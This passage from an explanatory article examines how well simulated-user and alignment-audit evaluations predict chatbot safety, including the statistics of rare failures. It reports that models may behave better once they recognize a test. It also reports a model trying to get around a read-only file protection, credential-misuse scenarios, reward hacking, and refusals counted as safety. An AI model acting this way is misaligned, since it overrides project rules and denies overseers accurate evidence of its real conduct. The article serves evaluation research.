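| Did the patient's suicide risk match the prompt? | In 71.6% of ratings |
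| Did the patient's openness about it match the prompt? | In 36.5% of ratings |

Alpha measures agreement beyond chance, and 0.81 is high. When the researchers counted the judge as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

The match rate for openness is about what chance would produce. Clinicians rated disclosure as low 27% of the time, moderate 45% and high 27%. If their ratings were unrelated to the prompts, between 27% and 45% would still match, depending on the mix of prompts. So there is little evidence that the prompts controlled how much the simulated patients revealed. This matters because a chatbot is most likely to miss patients who only hint at their thoughts.

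The judge's agreement with the clinicians can't make up for this. Both read the same text, and they can agree that a chatbot failed to ask about suicide even if no real patient would have written the messages before it. Alpha between GPT-4o and the clinicians' majority was 0.82 for patients whose communication the clinicians found unrealistic, 0.82 for moderately realistic ones and 0.76 for realistic ones. For the patients' overall presentation, the figures were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.80. The intervals overlap, so realism may make no difference to the judge's accuracy, and a high alpha doesn't show that the patients are realistic.

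An earlier version of the test had the opposite pattern. Clinicians gave the simulated users in the concept paper by Belli and colleagues a realism score of 4.1, but the judge's ratings matched theirs in only 41% to 60% of cases, depending on the aspect. Together, the two studies show that a test can do well on realism and poorly on judge agreement, or the reverse. They don't show that realism fell, because they used different conversations, raters and rubrics.

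The agreement figures come from trained and selected clinicians, and less practiced ones would probably agree less. The clinicians first practiced on 40 conversations. Six counselors and therapists began the training, but only the four who best matched an expert went on to rate, alongside two psychologists. The judges also missed 15% to 23% of the ratings in which a majority of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, and that miss rate matters more than alpha for a safety test.

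Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, employed all the authors and all six clinicians. One of the clinicians had helped write the patient profiles, and the researchers excluded that person's realism ratings. The code is public, so outside clinicians could repeat the study. This would be especially useful for the realism ratings, which depend most on the rater's impressions.

On this evidence, a developer can use the judge to score how chatbots behaved in these conversations, if people also check for the harmful cases it misses. The developer can't yet say how the chatbots would treat reticent patients. Grouping the conversations by how open the patient seemed to clinicians, rather than how open the patient was prompted to be, would partly address this.

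### When the system under test is the right judge

In an alignment audit, a tool such as Petri invents a situation in which a model, the target, could misbehave. The main worry about realism here is that the target may recognize the situation as a test and so behave better than it would in real use. If that happens, the third inference fails, however lifelike the audit looks to people.

The target itself is a suitable judge because the question is whether this particular model can tell an audit from real use. A person's opinion doesn't answer that, and neither does another model's, since Kissane and colleagues found that models differ dramatically in how well they spot audits. A judge that is worse at spotting audits than the target would make them look more realistic than they are to the target, and a better one would make them look less realistic.

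Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism win rates by having a copy of the target compare each audit with real transcripts and pick the more realistic of each pair. They then had the auditor revise its audits after feedback from a copy of the target.

| Target | Realism win rate before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
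| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Refinement helped with every target, but Opus 4.8 still picked the real transcript 93% of the time. A 50% win rate for the audit would mean the target can't distinguish it from the real transcript, but that standard is too strict for some topics. Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, and it ranked those with harmful requests as the least realistic. An audit about a harmful request could therefore score below 50% even if it were perfectly realistic. The fair comparison is with the win rate of real conversations on similar topics.

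The win rate can also overstate how realistic synthetic transcripts are. *Measuring eval awareness* (Menon) compared ten synthetic transcripts with ten real ones, showing each pair in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 favored whichever transcript came second, so the synthetic transcripts' win rate differed by 30 to 43 percentage points between the two positions, compared with 7 to 9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. With the order balanced, the synthetic transcripts still won 28% to 45% of comparisons judged by Sonnet 4.5. But when Sonnet 4.5 rated one transcript at a time, every synthetic transcript had a lower average score than every real one, which implies a win rate of zero. The target of an audit sees only one conversation, so a win rate of 26% doesn't mean that the audit would fool it a quarter of the time.

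### Selecting and scoring with the same model

The study by Ahlqvist and colleagues is also circular in one respect, because copies of the target gave the feedback, chose between candidate actions and then scored the finished audits. A simulator can learn to exploit the judge it is trained against, and an audit can exploit its judge in the same way.

The purpose is to build audits that this target can't recognize, so misleading it counts as success. The risk is that refinement finds wording that makes the target answer "real" when asked, without reducing its suspicion during the audit.

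The same study shows how much selection can inflate a win rate. The researchers also tried longer audits with several branches and kept the most realistic branch. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen branches had a win rate of 25.8% when the researchers scored them on the same comparisons they had used to choose them, but only 17.6% on separate comparisons. Refinement doesn't have this exact problem, because the target chose between possible next steps rather than finished audits. But the choosing and the scoring still depended on one model's judgments of realism.

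Better evidence comes from voiced suspicion, meaning the target's remarks during the audit that it may be in a test. Two models that had no part in choosing the actions, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored these remarks. Suspicion fell for all four targets, though less clearly for GPT-5.5, which had voiced very little to begin with. With the original version of the method, which only Opus 5 scored, the average suspicion score fell from 13% of the scale to 2% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 19% to under 1% for Opus 4.7.

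Different scorers measured this drop and the win rate, but the two results don't have entirely separate causes, since the target's feedback probably removed details that it would otherwise have remarked on. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, and the scorers could not always read the reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Still, the target behaved differently when nobody was asking it about realism, which an artifact of the win-rate prompt can't explain. Together, the two results make it likely that refined audits are harder to recognize, but they don't show that the targets usually fail to recognize them. For Opus 4.8, the win rate suggests that it usually does recognize them.

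A cleaner test would have one model give the feedback and choose the actions, and use the target only to score the result.

Making an audit more realistic can also change what it tests. GPT-5.5's audits departed furthest from their instructions, and their score for following them fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Win rates still rose among the audits that followed their instructions, so these departures don't explain the whole gain. Concerning behavior rose for three of the targets but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior had been drastic action that blunt scenarios provoked, and the refined audits were less blunt and built up more gradually. A target may therefore behave better in a more realistic test because the test no longer provokes it in the same way.

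### Audits that continue a real session

Another way to make an audit realistic is to start from a real session between a user and a coding agent. Lim and Neo (2026) did this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. In a continuation audit, the target reads the first part of the session. An auditor model then writes the user's next messages and the results of the target's actions, for at most three exchanges. Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, one for each combination of 100 public sessions, three scenarios and three targets.

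A judge compared some of these audits with 30 other real sessions. The audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they continued. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.0 to +1.5 percentage points. Audits of the same scenarios written from scratch had a win rate of 29%. A scan of all 900 audits found no target stating that it was in a test. The scan labeled five of the audits "unsure", as well as one of the 100 real sessions.

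These results are promising but less conclusive than they look. The win rates come from only ten sessions. The judge also read the real beginning along with the invented ending, so an audit and its source shared much of their text. Lim and Neo found that 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates lay between sessions, as expected if the judge was reacting mostly to the shared text. It would be more informative to show the judge a real beginning with two possible endings and ask which one really happened.

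DeepSeek V4 Flash both wrote the continuations and judged them. It was not one of the three targets, though it belongs to the same family as one of them, and it may be easy to fool. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used their targets as judges, unrefined audits had win rates of 1% to 14%, though the scenarios and real transcripts were different. Until the targets judge these audits, we won't know whether Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 Terra would recognize them.

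### Finding a failure and comparing two systems

How much realism matters depends on the claim. It matters least for the claim that a system can fail in a certain way. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the project's rules forbade editing a read-only file or changing its permissions. The judge found that Kimi K3 tried to get around the protection in 13 of 100 audits. One correct example is enough to show that the model can do this, and anyone can check an example by reading the transcript. A person reviewed ten audits from the read-only scenarios, reached a verdict on eight, and agreed with the judge on all eight.

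The simulated user's human-likeness hardly matters here, as long as a real user could make the same request and the same obstacle could arise. An artificial scenario can still mislead evaluators if the target takes it for fiction or a puzzle, so they should try to reproduce the failure in a more ordinary setting. Doubts about realism generally weaken good results more than bad ones, since a target may behave well in an obvious test because it is a test, but breaking an explicit rule there is still a violation.

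Saying that one system is safer than another takes more evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the protection in the same 100 sessions, so Kimi K3 did worse in that scenario, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A comparison like this is fair if the simulation's flaws affect every system equally, but often they don't. Suppose two mental-health chatbots differ in how they handle users who only hint at suicidal thoughts (all figures are invented).

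| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with users who speak openly | 2% | 6% |
| Fails with users who only hint | 30% | 10% |
| Overall in simulation, where 10% only hint | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Overall in real use, where 50% only hint | 16% | 8% |

A ranks as safer in the simulation, but B fails half as often in real use. The ranking would be wrong even if every simulated user were perfectly convincing. The developer can avoid this error by reporting results for the two kinds of user separately, which requires simulated users who differ in how much they disclose.

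How failure is defined can also determine which model looks safer. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and several general-purpose models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Ash answered directly 11.3% of the time and GPT-5 54.4%, and the researchers present this difference as a safety advantage for Ash. But by a calculation from their results, more than half of the gap comes from questions that clinicians had rated as low or very low risk, where a direct answer may be the right one. On the most dangerous questions, both models almost never answered directly. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the six authors.

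### No failures in 300 conversations

The hardest claim to support is that failures are rare. Suppose the shop simulates 300 conversations and the new chatbot never gives away another customer's address. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

- r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The shop can say the chatbot probably fails in fewer than 1% of conversations with customers like the simulated ones. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of conversations.

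Real customers may be different. Let u be the share of real customers who are unlike any of the simulated ones, and b the bound for the rest. The test has no information about the first group, so the shop can't rule out that the chatbot fails with all of them:

- overall bound = (1 − u) × b + u

If 20% of real customers are unlike the simulated ones, the bound is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 100%, or about 21%.

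| Share of real customers unlike the simulated ones | Bound after 300 conversations | Bound after 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The 21% is not an estimate of how often the chatbot fails. It is the most that the shop can rule out if it knows nothing about a fifth of its customers. Running ten times as many conversations with the same simulated customers barely changes it. Sixty conversations that represent the missing customers would help far more. If they also contained no failures, the bound for that group would be 4.9%, and the overall bound would fall to about 1.8%. (Because this combines two 95% bounds, the confidence is only guaranteed to be 90%.)

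A higher human-likeness score wouldn't reduce the bound either, because the judge can't notice who is missing from the test.

Even the 1% depends on several conditions:

- The conversations have to be independent. If the 300 come from ten personas and the chatbot always treats a given persona in the same way, the shop has really run ten tests, and the bound is 26%.
- The judge of conduct has to catch the failures. If it misses 20% of them at random, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test says nothing about that kind.
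- The chatbot needs an opportunity to fail. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the target could misuse a colleague's credentials, but in some audits it never came across them. Those audits don't count as evidence of good conduct.
- The chatbot has to behave as it would outside a test. If it recognizes simulated customers and treats them with special care, then no real customer is like the simulated ones, and the bound is 100%.

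The current version of *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) deals with some of these problems by increasing the number of personas from ten to 100 and recommending two conversations with each. If none of those 200 conversations failed, the bound on the failure rate would be 1.5%, or 3% if the chatbot always treated the same persona alike. Clinicians chose a mix of 30% high-risk, 30% medium-risk, 30% low-risk and 10% no-risk personas. This mix is sensible for finding failures but differs from the mix among real users, so the overall failure rate in the test doesn't estimate the rate in use. A developer who knows the real mix could reweight the results. The test also covers only the chatbot's text, not pop-up warnings or handovers to a person, and it treats each conversation as the user's first.

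A 1% failure rate may still be too high. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week express a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. Failing 1% of them would mean failing 12,000 people a week. To support an upper limit of three failures per 100,000 conversations, a tester would need about 100,000 conversations with no failures.

### Checking the forecast against real use

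Only data from real use can show whether a test predicts how a system will treat real people. Stamatis and colleagues used an LLM judge to search 20,000 real conversations with Ash for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. They found three self-harm cases in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources, or 0.015% of all conversations, and no such failures in cases of suicide risk. On the published test sets about suicide and self-harm, Ash had failed 0.4% to 11.3% of the time.

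The two sets of figures measure different things. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, while most real conversations involve no risk. The tests also used Ash without its safety classifier. And the count from real conversations is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the ones that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged. But the comparison still shows that a failure rate on a difficult test set can't be used to predict the failure rate in use.

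In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how a model would misbehave after release. At OpenAI, they took recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. The user messages were real, so there was no simulated user whose human-likeness had to be judged. GPT-5 labeled the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, it labeled the new model's real responses in the same way, so the forecasts could be checked.

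For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts for disallowed content correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But for the rates that did change, the forecasts were better than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

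In their worst forecast for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of one form of reward hacking per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An unrealistic environment can therefore hide a problem even when the simulation uses real users' words.

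This check can also miss misbehavior, because the same model labeled the responses before and after release. Any kind of misbehavior that the model fails to detect would be missing from both the forecast and the result, so people need to read a sample of the responses it labeled harmless.

Most outside testers have no access to such data. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on public chat logs were weaker but still informative, and the shop has its own logs. It could take real customers' messages, have the new chatbot write the next reply, and compare the failure rate with the rate in the simulated conversations. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the simulation, regardless of its human-likeness score.

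### What each claim requires

| Claim | Evidence required | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | A transcript that a qualified person has checked, from a situation that could really arise | Treat the result as a lead, and try to reproduce it in a more ordinary setting |
| System A is safer than system B in the test | The same users and tasks for both, a definition of failure that doesn't reward unnecessary refusals, and a conduct judge whose errors are known for each system | Have people rate a sample from both systems before ranking them |
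| System A is safer than system B in real use | The same ranking for every important kind of user, or a comparison with real people | Report each kind of user separately and name no overall winner |
| The system can't tell that it is in a test | The system's own realism win rate, in both orders, close to that of real transcripts on similar topics, and no more voiced suspicion than in real use | Count the failures, but don't treat good conduct as reassurance |
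| Failures are rare with users like the simulated ones | Enough independent conversations, each with an opportunity to fail, a conduct judge that catches most failures, and evidence that the system doesn't behave better in tests | Report the wider bound, and have people look for failures that the judge missed |
| Failures are rare in real use | All the evidence for the previous claim, plus the share of real users whom the test covers and forecasts that have held up after earlier releases | State the bound with the uncovered share included, test the missing users, and release in stages with monitoring and a way to stop |
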